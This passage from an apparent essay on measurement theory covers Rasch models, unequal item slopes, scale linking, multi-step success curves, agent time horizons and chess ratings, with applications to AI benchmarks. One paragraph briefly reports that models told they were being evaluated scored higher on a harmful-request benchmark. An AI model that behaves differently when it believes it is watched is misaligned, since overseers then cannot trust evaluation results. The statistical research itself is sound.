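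The algebra also lets us test the model without estimating ability or difficulty. Suppose Ann and Ben each solve exactly one of the two problems, and not the same one. Under the Rasch model, Ann is as likely to have solved A as B, however much stronger than Ben she is. If, across many such pairs, the stronger solver usually solved B, the model is wrong.

Rasch (1977), in *On Specific Objectivity*, credits the economist Ragnar Frisch with making him see why this matters. In 1959 Rasch was explaining a related model of reading speed to Frisch, who listened politely until the reader's parameter dropped out of a formula. "It was eliminated, that is most interesting!" Frisch said, and repeated it several times. Rasch had been using the model since the early 1950s, but he didn't ask which other models share the property until some days after this conversation.

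### What the word "specific" restricts

Rasch added "specific" to limit the claim to a frame of reference, which consists of a set of objects, a set of agents that act on them, and the possible outcomes. In a test, the objects are the solvers, the agents are the problems, and the outcomes are right or wrong answers.

Rasch's example is a pair of ashtrays dropped from six heights. Both survive the two lowest falls and break in the two highest. At the two middle heights, only the light one breaks. The statement "The heavy ashtray is more solid" is therefore true at the middle heights and false at the others, and he calls such a comparison local. A comparison that gives the same result at every height is global. If a comparison is global for every pair of objects in the frame, it is specifically objective within that frame.

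Wright's *The origin of the Rasch model* reprints the preface to Rasch's 1960 book, which contains the same restriction. Rasch asks that the comparison of two problems not depend on which individuals "within a class considered" attempted them. He also thought it was too early to put the methods into practice, because they still needed to be confirmed with other tests and other groups of people.

Finding a class of problems that fits the model can take deliberate work. Wright recounts that an intelligence test the Danish military used in the early 1950s did not fit, and that Rasch noticed it mixed quite different kinds of subject matter. Borge Prien, who worked for the military psychologists, then wrote four separate tests in six months. Each contained items of one kind, from very easy to very difficult, and the developers changed or dropped items that did not seem to work. Any good fit afterwards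 therefore applied to problems written and selected for the purpose.

Extending a frame takes new evidence. *On Specific Objectivity* describes how physicists could have found the gas law by experiment, comparing temperatures at a fixed volume, then volumes, then amounts of gas, then different gases. The pattern could have failed at any of these steps, and it does fail when the molecules are too close together. Rasch warns that a relationship found with some factor held constant may be one that "changes its character totally" when that factor takes a new value.

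When only people take a test, the kind of solver doesn't vary. Human results could fit the Rasch model perfectly with problem B one logit harder than problem A, and machine results could fit it perfectly with B two logits easier, yet nobody could infer either result from the other. Students' results on school problems also contain no information about research problems they never attempted. People can reasonably extend a law beyond the cases tested when they know something relevant about the new cases. Rasch expected some of his ashtray comparisons to hold for other ashtrays and other heights, and that expectation relied on knowledge of falls and ashtrays. Kordi and colleagues found weak correlations between human-oriented and model-based difficulty, which is evidence against expecting comparisons between problems to carry over from people to machines.

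The frame also includes the testing conditions. Takayama and Shimizu combined records for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, from two public sources. One recorded the probability a language model gave the right option, and the other recorded only whether its answer was correct. The ability estimates shifted systematically between the two protocols. Their method assigns each question the same difficulty and slope for every group of models, and they note that this assumes the questions work the same way in all groups.

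### When problems have different slopes

Ability cancels from the difference in logits between two problems only if they have the same slope. Suppose A has slope 1 and difficulty 0, while B has slope 2 and difficulty 1. For a solver of ability θ, the logit of success is θ on A and 2(θ − 1) on B, so the difference is 2 − θ.

| Solver's ability | Logit on A | Logit on B | Difference | Success on A | Success on B |
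|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 50% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | −2 | 98.2% | 99.75% |

A researcher who tested only solvers at 0 would report that B is two logits harder than A, while one who tested only solvers at 4 would report that B is two logits easier. Both would be right about their own solvers, and there is no gap between the problems that is independent of the solvers. Andrich (1998) makes the same point about tests in general, noting that if slopes differ, even the order of the difficulties can depend on who takes the test.

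The two-parameter model still gives the problems difficulties of 0 and 1, but these are the abilities at which a solver has a 50% chance of success, so the gap of 1 holds only at that success rate. Solvers reach 88.1% on both problems at the same ability, and they reach 98.2% on B at an ability of 3, one unit lower than on A.

Much smaller differences in slope also matter over a wide range of ability. With slopes of 1 and 1.1, the logit difference between two problems changes by 0.1 for each unit of ability. Across a group of people whose abilities span two units, it changes by 0.2 logits, which a modest study could easily miss. Between the weakest person in the group and a machine ten units above them, it changes by one logit.

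Unequal slopes matter less when comparing large sets of problems. If a solver's logits are averaged over each set, ability cancels from the difference as long as the two sets have the same average slope. Slopes that vary independently of difficulty are therefore tolerable for a claim such as "the test problems were three logits harder than the training problems". But if harder problems tend to have steeper curves, as Lord found in his human test data, the gap between an easy set and a hard set depends on the solver, however many problems each set contains.

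Andrich would not estimate separate slopes, because doing so gives up the invariance that justifies the model. On this view, researchers should look for problems that meet the requirement, as Prien did. That is practical for someone writing an intelligence test. But nobody can rewrite an open problem in mathematics to adjust its slope, and a scale that excludes such problems can't measure their difficulty.

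Recent AI data do not support equal slopes. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from up to 192 language models on eight benchmarks. The benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. A "success" here is whichever response the benchmark rewards. Letting each question have its own slope improved the fit on all eight benchmarks, with p-values below 10^−109.

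Two standard criteria that weigh fit against the number of parameters gave different results. AIC favoured separate slopes on all eight benchmarks, while BIC favoured equal slopes on seven. With about 170 models per benchmark, each added slope incurs a penalty of roughly 5.1 points under BIC and 2 under AIC, and separate slopes added hundreds of parameters. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute the BIC result to this penalty, because the fitted slopes varied about tenfold within every benchmark. That seems right, and the BIC result is better read as a sign that 170 models are too few to estimate each slope precisely than as evidence that the slopes are equal.

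Some of the tenfold spread must be noise. When the researchers split the models into two halves and fitted each separately, the 25 steepest questions in one half kept only 28% of their slope in the other half on AdvBench, and 38% on HarmBench. Adding statistical priors to restrain extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. The test of equal slopes also treats the models as independent solvers, although 36 of the 192 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Treating related models as independent exaggerates significance, but correcting for this is unlikely to overturn such a strong result.

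All of this evidence concerns safety behaviour, and slopes on mathematics or programming problems could be more alike. The same data also show that a frame can be too narrow to hold two safety benchmarks. Models that did better on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering requests that only look harmful. The difference in difficulty between a HarmBench question and an OR-Bench-Hard question therefore depends on the model, since a strict model will find the first easy and the second hard, and a permissive model the reverse.

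### Problems that nobody solves

The comparison uses only solvers who get exactly one of the two problems right. If every solver gets both right or both wrong, the difference in difficulty can't be estimated.

Suppose instead that 30 people solve A and nobody solves B. As with any problem above the human range, the best estimate of B's difficulty is infinite, but the data still give a lower bound on the gap between A and B. If B were less than 2.25 logits harder than A, people who solved exactly one of the two would have solved A less than 90.5% of the time, and the chance of all 30 solving A would be below 5%. With 300 people, the lower bound rises to 4.6 logits. Each tenfold increase in the number of solvers adds about 2.3 logits, but no number of failures on B gives an upper bound. For problems that everyone solves, the data give only an upper bound on difficulty.

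Researchers usually drop problems that every model solves or that no model solves before fitting. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept 5,067 of 5,255 questions after removing those that had no answers or on which every model had the same result. This is sensible for comparing models, but it means the fitted scale stops at the hardest question some model got right, and its range of difficulties depends on the available solvers as well as the questions.

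Benchmark designers often include problems beyond that point on purpose. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) describes ProofGrid, a benchmark whose 15 tasks require models to write, check or repair formal proofs. It includes challenge tasks that no model had solved when the paper was written. If no model gets any item in a task right, a two-parameter analysis can rank that task as harder than the others but can't estimate how much harder it is.

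Their software also finds the first substantive error in a failed proof, so it might be possible to compare unsolved problems by how far solvers get. But Rasch's definition includes the outcomes in the frame of reference, so a scale built on partial progress is a new scale. Someone has to show that its intervals agree with the old scale's on problems that models sometimes solve.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that a benchmark becomes obsolete when most models score above 90%, and that it isn't a problem if only the top few do. This is right for ranking the whole field, but the top few matter most for extending a scale upward, because only they can solve the harder problems. If they solve every problem in the benchmark, it can't connect those harder problems to the rest of the scale.

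### When the unit changes

The Rasch model can fit perfectly in two frames of reference and still measure in different units. Suppose every problem in a frame has the same slope k, so that

logit of success = k × (ability − difficulty)

Ability still cancels, and the odds in the comparison of A and B become e^(k × (difficulty of B − difficulty of A)). If k is 1 in one frame and 1.5 in another, the same two problems lie one logit apart in the first and 1.5 logits apart in the second. This discrepancy isn't visible within either frame. *Objectivity, Units of Measurement and Zeroes*, a note on a website devoted to Rasch's methods, points out that comparisons that don't depend on the sample still don't determine the absolute unit or the absolute zero.

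The unit of the scale can change even when the problems and the machine stay the same. Suppose a machine makes three independent attempts at each problem and succeeds if at least two are right. A problem that is one logit below the machine's ability on single attempts is then 1.53 logits below it, and a problem two logits below is then 3.20 below. A researcher who scored humans on single attempts and machines on getting at least two of three right would find the machines' difficulty scale stretched by at least half.

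### Carrying the scale upward

Adding distances measured with different solvers extends the scale to harder problems. Suppose students sometimes solve the problems in sets 1 and 2, and machines sometimes solve those in sets 2 and 3. The students' results give the distance from set 1 to set 2, and the machines' results give the distance from set 2 to set 3. The sum of these distances places set 3 relative to set 1.

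Rasch's reading research used a chain of this kind. In 1951 the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs wanted to know how 125 former pupils with serious reading difficulties had developed over their school years. The pupils had read harder texts as they improved, so their scores were not directly comparable. So in January 1952 about 500 children in the third to seventh school years each read two or three of the texts, and Rasch compared neighbouring texts using the results of children who had read both.

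Linking two problems on the scale requires solvers who get exactly one of them right. If the problems are one logit apart, estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.1 logits takes about 510 such cases. If they are three logits apart, it takes about 2,200, because solvers so rarely get only the harder one right. The solvers' ability also needs to be close to the problems' difficulty. Solvers six logits above the easier of two problems one logit apart would need about 56,000 attempts at the pair to produce 510 such cases.

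A researcher could collect responses by running one strong model repeatedly. If the Rasch model is true, this is as good as using many models, because the solver's ability cancels out of the comparison. But as Takayama and Shimizu point out, repeated queries to the same model do not add independent solvers. The researcher gets a precise estimate of the difficulty gap for that model, but no evidence that a second model would show the same gap.

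Random errors along the chain partly offset one another, so their total grows with the square root of the number of links, but a drift in the unit compounds with each link.

| Number of links | Total random error, at 0.1 logits a link | Size of the last link's unit error, at 10% drift a link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 logits | factor of 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.22 logits | factor of 1.61 |
| 10 | 0.32 logits | factor of 2.59 |

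Suppose each of five links spans two logits in the original unit, but the scale stretches by a further 10% at each link. The researcher would measure 2.2 logits on the first link, 3.2 on the fifth, and 13.4 across all five, compared with 10 in the original unit. The reported random error would be only 0.22 logits. Collecting more data would reduce the random error but not the 3.4-logit discrepancy.

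Problems shared between neighbouring groups can reveal the drift. One shared problem is enough to line up the zeros, but checking the unit takes at least two of different difficulty. If they are 2 logits apart for the weaker group and 2.2 for the stronger group, the scale may have stretched by 10%. But if each gap has a standard error of 0.1, the 0.2 difference between the gaps has a standard error of 0.14, so a link precise enough to line up the zeros can easily be too imprecise to detect the change of unit.

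Rescaling every link to match the one below adds uncertainty. With one such pair of problems per link, each correction is uncertain by about 7%, and five multiplied together by about 16%. Many shared problems would reduce this uncertainty and help show what kind of change has taken place. If all the gaps stretch by the same proportion, a change of unit explains it. If some stretch and others shrink or reverse, the two groups find different things hard, and no rescaling will put both groups on one scale. A steady stretch or squeeze is a realistic worry because harder problems often have more steps, which can itself change the slope.

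The solvers used to link two sets of problems also have to stay the same between them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one hosted model's results on TruthfulQA differed from its results two months earlier on 33.6% of questions, compared with the 2.0% they expected from resampling. Telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible raised their estimated ability on HarmBench by a median of 1.69 logits. A researcher who linked two sets by testing such a model on them months apart, or under different instructions, would mistake a change in the model for a difference in difficulty.

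## Problems with many steps and the shape of the success curve

A long proof or a large program is right only if every part is right, so a solver who rarely makes a mistake on any one step can still fail most of the time. If each step follows the Rasch model, the whole problem does not, because the log-odds of solving it do not rise linearly with the solver's ability.

### From one step to ten

Suppose a problem needs k equally difficult steps, and a solver succeeds on each one independently with probability p. Set the difficulty of a step at 0, so that the logit of p is the solver's step ability, θ. The chance of solving the whole problem is p^k, and

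logit of success = ln(p^k / (1 − p^k))

A strong solver fails a single step with a small probability, about e^(−θ). The k small chances of failure nearly add up, so the solver fails the whole problem with probability of about k × e^(−θ), and

logit of success ≈ θ − ln k

One more unit of step ability raises the log-odds of success by one logit, as it would on a single-step problem. The extra steps only lower the log-odds by a constant.

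For a weak solver, p itself is about e^θ, so p^k is about e^(kθ), and

logit of success ≈ kθ

When p is near 0, one more unit adds about k logits, because the solver improves on every step and needs all of them. In general, the slope is k / (1 + p + p² + … + p^(k−1)), which falls smoothly from k to 1 as p rises from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for ten steps.

| Step ability | Success on one step | Success on all ten | Logit for the whole problem | Logits gained from the row above |
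|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | −6.93 | |
| 1 | 73.1% | 4.4% | −3.09 | 3.84 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 28.1% | −0.94 | 2.15 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 61.5% | 0.47 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 83.4% | 1.61 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 93.5% | 2.67 | 1.05 |

The first improvement in step ability looks more than three and a half times as large as the last when both are measured in logits on the whole problem.

That alone doesn't prove the logit scale wrong. There is no special reason to treat step ability as the true scale, and if every problem had ten steps, we could measure ability by success on whole problems instead. But the logit scale can fail when it includes both short and long problems. For example, the ten-step problem is harder than a single-step problem of difficulty 4 for a solver at 0, whose logits are −6.9 on the long problem and −4 on the short one, but easier for a solver at 5, whose logits are 2.7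 and 1. This reversal violates independence, the first condition of conjoint measurement, and no stretching of the scale can remove it.

Problems that differ only in their number of steps are better behaved. Taking logarithms of p^k twice gives

ln(−ln P(success)) = ln k + ln(−ln p)

The number of steps and the solver's ability now combine by addition, as Kristof found for curves that are powers of one another. These problems therefore have an interval scale, but it is ln k rather than the logit scale. In ln k, going from 10 steps to 20 is the same distance as going from 50 to 100. In logits, going from 10 steps to 20 lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.73 for a solver at step ability 5, 1.52 for a solver at 2, and 3.18 for a solver at 1.

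### What human tests show

Test publishers ran into a similar problem decades ago when they put tests for successive school grades on one scale. They often used the three-parameter logistic model, which adds a floor for lucky guesses to the two-parameter model. As the tests got harder, the slopes tended to rise, while the abilities and difficulties bunched together. Yen (1985), in *Increasing Item Complexity*, examined whether this "scale shrinkage" occurs because harder questions are also more complex. Yen approximated the estimates a one-ability model would give if the answers depended on several abilities, and correctly predicted the shrinkage in several simulated data sets. Complexity can therefore shrink a scale, though simulations can't establish that it did so in schools.

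The shrinkage was less general than the early work suggested. Dadey and Briggs (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments*, compared 16 US states' scales for grades 3 to 8. The spread of scores tended to fall from grade to grade in nine states for reading and in only five for mathematics, mostly by small amounts. But growth slowed almost everywhere. The average yearly gain in mathematics fell from 0.53 standard deviations between grades 3 and 4 to 0.33 between grades 7 and 8. Older children may really learn less in a year, so slower growth is not by itself evidence of a faulty scale.

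It could, however, come from the curve. Samejima (2000), in *Logistic Positive Exponent Family of Models*, questioned the habit of assuming that success curves are symmetric, with the upper half a mirror image of the lower half. Samejima's alternative raises the logistic curve to a power:

P(success) = [1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))]^ξ

When the exponent ξ is a whole number, this is the k-step model. An exponent below 1 bends the curve the other way, as when a problem can be solved by any of several routes. Bolt, Deng and Lee (2014), in *IRT Model Misspecification and Measurement of Growth in Vertical Scaling*, simulated answers from such curves and fitted the standard two- and three-parameter models to them. The misfit looked negligible, but the fitted scales showed growth slowing from grade to grade, and this slowdown was purely an artefact.

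A certification test for information technology workers came close to an experiment on the number of steps. It showed the answer options one at a time in random order, and the examinee accepted or rejected each. The question ended at the first mistake, or once the examinee had accepted every correct option. A question with one correct option could therefore require anywhere from one to four right decisions, depending on the random order. Bolt, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Application of Asymmetric IRT Modeling to Discrete-Option Multiple-Choice Test Items*, analysed 648 people's answers to 83 questions.

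| Decisions required | Average success rate | Average fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 37% | 1.49 |
| 4 | 31% | 1.82 |

A model in which only the exponent varied with the number of decisions fitted better than one in which both the slope and the difficulty varied (41,478 against 41,790, on a criterion where lower is better). It also spread the strongest examinees further apart. If the steps were equal and independent, the exponent would be proportional to the number of decisions, but a model with that restriction scored 41,550, worse than the model with free exponents. The number of steps bent the curve in the predicted direction, but by less than the simple formula implies.

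Ordinary tests rarely vary the number of steps so neatly, which makes the bend in the curve hard to see. Huang, Bolt and Lyu (2024), in *Investigating item complexity as a source of cross-national DIF in TIMSS*, simulated 20 countries with 10,000 pupils each. They gave one question an exponent of 15 and made it work identically in every country. When they fitted the two-parameter model, the question appeared to work very differently in the strongest and weakest countries. Their index of this difference was 0.817, where 0.8 counts as large, and it fell to 0.007 when they used the correct exponent.

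They then analyzed real answers from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. The symmetric and asymmetric models had almost identical likelihoods, but on up to half of the mathematics questions, some exponent other than 1 cut the discrepancy between high- and low-scoring countries by more than half. They tried six exponents on each question, so some of these reductions may be due to chance. The simulation still matters for extending a scale beyond the human range, because it shows that a curve can fit well overall and yet be wrong when used to compare groups of very different ability. Bolt and Liao (2022), in *Item Complexity*, add that researchers easily miss such asymmetry because the ability scale is flexible enough to absorb it.

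Harder questions don't always bend the curve the way extra steps would. About half of the improved TIMSS questions needed exponents below 1. Liao, Bolt and Kim (2024), in *Curvilinearity in the Reference Composite and Practical Implications for Measurement*, studied a 20-question reading test taken by 76,080 young children, which ran from naming letters to filling in blanks. The best exponents they found were 5 for the easy letter-naming questions and 0.4 for the harder ones. They attribute the pattern to two related skills lying along one scale, where letter recognition matters most at the bottom and decoding at the top. A model with two separate abilities fitted better than any of their single-scale models. A bent curve can therefore be a sign of many steps or of a change in the skill the problems require.

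### Two curves for the same tasks

For AI agents, the number of steps has a rough stand-in, which is how long the task takes a person. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted a logistic curve to agents' success on tasks of different lengths in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its formula is

logit of success = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here t is the typical time taken by people who completed the task, and h is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Each agent has its own h and its own slope, β. Rasch analysis estimates difficulties from the solvers' results, but METR based them on the human completion times. Under this formula, doubling a task's length always lowers a given agent's log-odds of success by 0.69β logits, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. The fit was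 fairly good, apart from a jump in success rates between tasks shorter than a minute and longer ones.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, at a rate λ. Its chance of getting through a task of t minutes is then

P(success) = e^(−λt)

This is the k-step model with minutes in place of steps. It gives the same answer whether one treats an hour's work as one task or as six ten-minute tasks in a row, and doubling the length squares the success rate. Taking logarithms twice gives

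ln(−ln P(success)) = ln t + ln λ

The expression on the left is the complementary log-log of the failure rate, which replaces the logit as the link function. Both models put a task's difficulty at ln t, so the distances between tasks are the same in both, but a given distance changes an agent's success rate by different amounts. The table compares the two models for agents with the same time horizon, using β = 1 for METR's curve.

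| Task length as a multiple of the time horizon | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on METR's curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| 0.5 | 70.7% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |

If β is 1, the chance of failure on short tasks is proportional to task length under both curves, which run parallel about 0.37 logits apart. They differ much more on long tasks. At ten times its horizon, an agent that follows METR's curve still succeeds about one time in eleven, while an agent with a constant failure rate succeeds about one time in a thousand. If β is not 1, the curves aren't parallel even on short tasks.

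The curves also imply different horizons at higher success rates. With a constant failure rate, an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. On METR's curve with β = 1, it is 0.25 times. METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in its data. This ratio is 0.25, but Ord considered 0.32 to be within the margin of error. Ord judged by eye that the two curves fitted the six agents about equally well, and preferred the constant rate because it needs one fewer parameter.

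### Tests on newer data

Researchers soon tried the Weibull curve, e^(−(t/s)^κ), which has a scale s and a shape κ. A shape of 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a shape below 1 gives a rate that appears to fall as the task goes on. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Hamilton (2026) found shapes of 0.6 to 0.9 for state-of-the-art models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then abandoned the original hypothesis, writing that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life".

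A constant failure rate was not the best description of success across METR's tasks. It is harder to establish whether the rate also varies within each task, because some tasks are harder per minute than others, as Ord noted in a 2025 footnote. The long tasks that an agent completes are mostly those that are easy per minute, so the average success curve falls more slowly than a single task's curve would.

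A short calculation shows how misleading the average can be. Suppose every task has its own constant failure rate, and these rates follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. Averaging e^(−λt) over the tasks gives

P(success) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

This is exactly METR's logistic curve with β = 1, although no individual task follows it. Zhao shows that a suitable mixture of constant rates can produce any METR curve with β of 1 or less, and that a failure rate that rises during each task could produce the same curve. Testing more tasks of the same kind would make the average more precise but would not show which explanation is correct.

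Running an agent on the same task several times helps show how its failure rate changes within a task. With a constant failure rate λ, the chance that two independent runs of a task of length t both succeed is e^(−2λt), the same as the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. By the same reasoning, the four-run horizon, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time, should be a quarter of the single-run horizon. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's (2026) analysis of METR's runs, in which the four-run horizon was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model that corresponds to a Weibull shape of about 1.6 within each task, so the failure rate would rise as the agent works. Mixing easy and hard tasks would then have made a rising failure rate look like a falling one.

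That conclusion assumes that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task of the same kind. Zhao tested this in four preregistered experiments on two open-weight models, using a task in which a program could check every step. In all four, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. The longer lists in the prompt seem to have caused most of the drop on one model and about half on the other. So the difficulty of a step depended on the length of the whole task. If real tasks behave the same way, doubling the number of steps lowers success by more than the k-step formula predicts, and ln k understates the distance between short and long problems.

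### Recovering from errors

Steps may also depend on one another, which would reduce the bend. If an agent that succeeds on one step of a problem were certain to succeed on the rest, a ten-step problem would have the same success curve as a single step. Real problems presumably fall between this extreme and full independence, so the slope for weak solvers is less than k.

A more important objection is that solvers check their work, so one mistake need not ruin the whole attempt. People in METR's data succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though mixing people of different ability would also flatten the curve.

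The effect of recovery on the logits depends on how the solver recovers. Suppose a solver notices every failed step and can retry it once, with the same chance of success. A step then fails only if both tries fail, which has probability (1 − p)². For a strong solver this is about e^(−2θ), so the logit for the whole problem is about 2θ − ln k, and its slope in θ is 2 instead of 1.

| Step ability | Ten steps, no second tries | Ten steps, one second try each |
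|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.93 | −2.82 |
| 1 | −3.09 | −0.11 |
| 2 | −0.94 | 1.87 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 3.78 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 5.73 |
| 5 | 2.67 | 7.71 |

Above a step ability of 1, each additional unit adds between 1.9 and 2.0 logits. Second tries remove nearly all of the bend in this range, but they also double the number of logits each unit adds for strong solvers, much as requiring two successes in three attempts would.

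Giving solvers a second chance can reverse the bend. In a chapter of *Quantitative Psychology Research* (2016), Lee and Bolt describe questions that a person can answer correctly by working out the answer or, if that fails, by making an informed guess. On such questions, the logit rises faster for strong solvers than for weak ones. The same is true of a whole problem that a solver may retry until a reliable checker accepts the answer.

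The effect of second tries depends heavily on whether the solver notices its errors. Suppose the solver in the table overlooks one failed step in ten and gets a second try only at the others. For a strong solver, two failures in a row are so rare that almost every remaining failure is an overlooked one, which second tries can't fix. An extra unit of step ability then adds about 1.5 logits at a step ability of 2, but only about 1.05 at a step ability of 5.

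## Testing the model where success is nearly certain or nearly impossible

Extra steps, retries and overlooked errors all change the shape of the success curve, and much of the change appears where solvers almost always succeed or almost always fail. Even for a single-step problem, success rates in the middle of the range are a poor guide to these extremes. Two standard curves agree closely when the gap between a solver's ability and a problem's difficulty is moderate, but the failure rates they predict for a very strong solver differ by a factor of more than 200.

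### The logistic curve and the normal curve

The usual alternative to the logistic curve is the cumulative normal curve, which Perline and colleagues mentioned as another link function that gives an additive scale. It follows if a solver's performance varies between attempts with normally distributed error. Dividing the gap by 1.702 before applying the normal curve keeps the two curves within one percentage point of each other. Takayama and Shimizu include the same constant in their formula.

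| Gap in logits | Failures per 1,000, logistic | Failures per 1,000, normal | Logits inferred from the normal failure rate | Attempts needed to tell the curves apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 269 | 278 | 0.95 | 24,000 |
| 2 | 119 | 120 | 1.99 | 1,900,000 |
| 3 | 47 | 39 | 3.20 | 6,300 |
| 4 | 18 | 9.4 | 4.66 | 2,000 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 0.21 | 8.46 | 2,500 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.0013 | 13.55 | 8,900 |

The last column gives approximately how many attempts a test needs to pick the right curve 95% of the time, whichever one is true. Near two logits, where the curves cross, it needs almost two million. It needs the fewest between four and six logits. Beyond that, the curves differ by a larger factor, but failures become so rare that the test needs more attempts again.

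The fourth column shows why the choice of curve matters for equal intervals. If the normal curve is correct, its scale is the additive one, and the steps from 0 to 2 and from 6 to 8 are equal. But a researcher who converted the failure rates to logits would measure the first step as 2.0 and the second as 5.1. Far out in the tail, the log-odds under the normal curve grow roughly with the square of the gap.

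These sample sizes assume that the researcher already knows the gap. A failure rate of 1.8% on its own fits both curves, since it corresponds to a gap of 4 on the logistic curve and 3.57 on the normal one. The gap therefore has to come from other results, preferably ones in the range where the curves agree. Two solvers and two problems are enough:

| | Hard problem | Easy problem |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker solver | 12% | 88% |
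| Stronger solver | 88% | to be measured |

On either curve, a success rate of 88% puts the solver about two units above the problem, and 12% puts it about two units below. The weaker solver is therefore two units above the easy problem and two below the hard one, so the problems are four units apart. The stronger solver is two units above the hard problem, so it is six above the easy one. For the empty cell, which is the stronger solver on the easy problem, the logistic curve predicts 2.5 failures per 1,000 attempts and the normal curve predicts 0.21.

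With 1,000 attempts in each of the other three cells, the predicted gap of six has a standard error of about 0.17. Within two standard errors, the logistic prediction is 1.8 to 3.4 failures per 1,000 attempts, and the normal prediction is 0.1 to 0.4. About 2,500 attempts in the last cell would usually be enough to distinguish the two. An unequal slope on one of the problems could produce the same discrepancy, so the researcher would have to repeat the test with many pairs of problems.

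### Fit statistics and cancellation checks

Most Rasch analyses don't test the tails in this way. They report two statistics called infit and outfit, which compare each response x (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) with the predicted probability P:

outfit = average of (x − P)² / (P(1 − P))

infit = sum of (x − P)² / sum of P(1 − P)

Infit and outfit should both be close to 1 if the model is right. Outfit is erratic in the tails because it divides each squared error by a very small number before averaging. At a gap of six logits, one failure adds 403 to the sum being averaged, while one success adds 0.0025. With 100 responses at that gap, there is a 78% chance that all are successes, which makes outfit about 0.0025. A single failure raises it to about 4, so outfit cannot come out near 1 even when the model is exactly right.

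Infit avoids these jumps by giving more weight to responses whose outcome is uncertain, but this leaves the tails with almost no influence. Suppose there are 900 responses at a gap of zero and 100 at a gap of six logits. If the true failure rate at six logits were ten times the predicted one, infit would rise by only about 0.01, which is too little to notice. Outfit would rise to about 1.9 on average, because there would be two or three failures where the model predicted almost none. Counting those failures directly would be just as informative.

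Other researchers test the cancellation conditions while allowing for chance. George Karabatsos proposed a Bayesian check of this kind for Rasch data in 2001 and extended it in 2004 to sixteen axioms of choice and measurement, including double cancellation. The method estimates the true success rates assuming they satisfy the axioms, then measures how far the observed rates depart from those estimates. Domingue improved the method, tested it in simulations and applied it to a reading test whose designers had aimed for equal intervals. Karabatsos's *On Bayesian Testing of Additive Conjoint Measurement Axioms Using Synthetic Likelihood* (2018) added a single test of the whole hierarchy of cancellation conditions.

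These checks need a lot of data even in ordinary tests. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*, a preprint, simulated tests that did and did not satisfy the Rasch model. With 250 respondents, the check had little power to detect the violations. With 1,000, it worked quite consistently. The raw violation rate also can't be interpreted on its own, so researchers have to compare it with the rate that arises by chance in simulated data that fit the model.

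A sample of 1,000 attempts is much less informative in the tails, because at a gap of six logits it would contain only two or three failures. A researcher would need about 15,000 attempts at each gap to establish reliably that a solver fails more often at six logits than at seven. Even then, the check couldn't distinguish the logistic curve from the normal one, because both give additive scales.

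### Chess results at large rating gaps

Chess offers millions of results for testing the model, including many between players of very unequal strength. ChessBase India's *The origin and accuracy of Elo rating* explains that Elo originally assumed playing strength follows a normal distribution. People now usually write the Elo curve as a logistic one, but FIDE's official table of expected scores still follows the normal curve closely. At a 200-point lead, both curves give the favourite an expected score of 76%.

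| Rating lead | FIDE's table | Normal curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | 93% | 92.7% | 91.5% |
| 500 | 96% | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| 600 | 98% | 98.3% | 96.9% |
| 736 | 100% | 99.5% | 98.6% |

In *The Elo rating system* (2011), Jeff Sonas, a statistician who advises FIDE, compared the table with 1.54 million games played between 2007 and 2010. Favourites scored less than the table predicted at moderate rating gaps. With a 240-point lead, for example, they scored about 76% instead of 80%. Shrinking every gap to five sixths of its size made the predictions fit the results.

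After the same shrinkage, the normal and logistic curves both fit the middle of the range, although Sonas called the curve logistic. At a lead of exactly 400 points, favourites scored 88.2% in 836 games. The shrunken normal curve gives 88.0% and the shrunken logistic curve 87.2%. These differ by less than the sampling error, which is about one percentage point. At leads of 700 to 900 points, favourites typically scored between 98% and 100%. The normal curve gives 98.0% to 99.6% over that range, and the logistic curve 96.6% to 98.7%. In these games, at least, the tail looks more normal than logistic.

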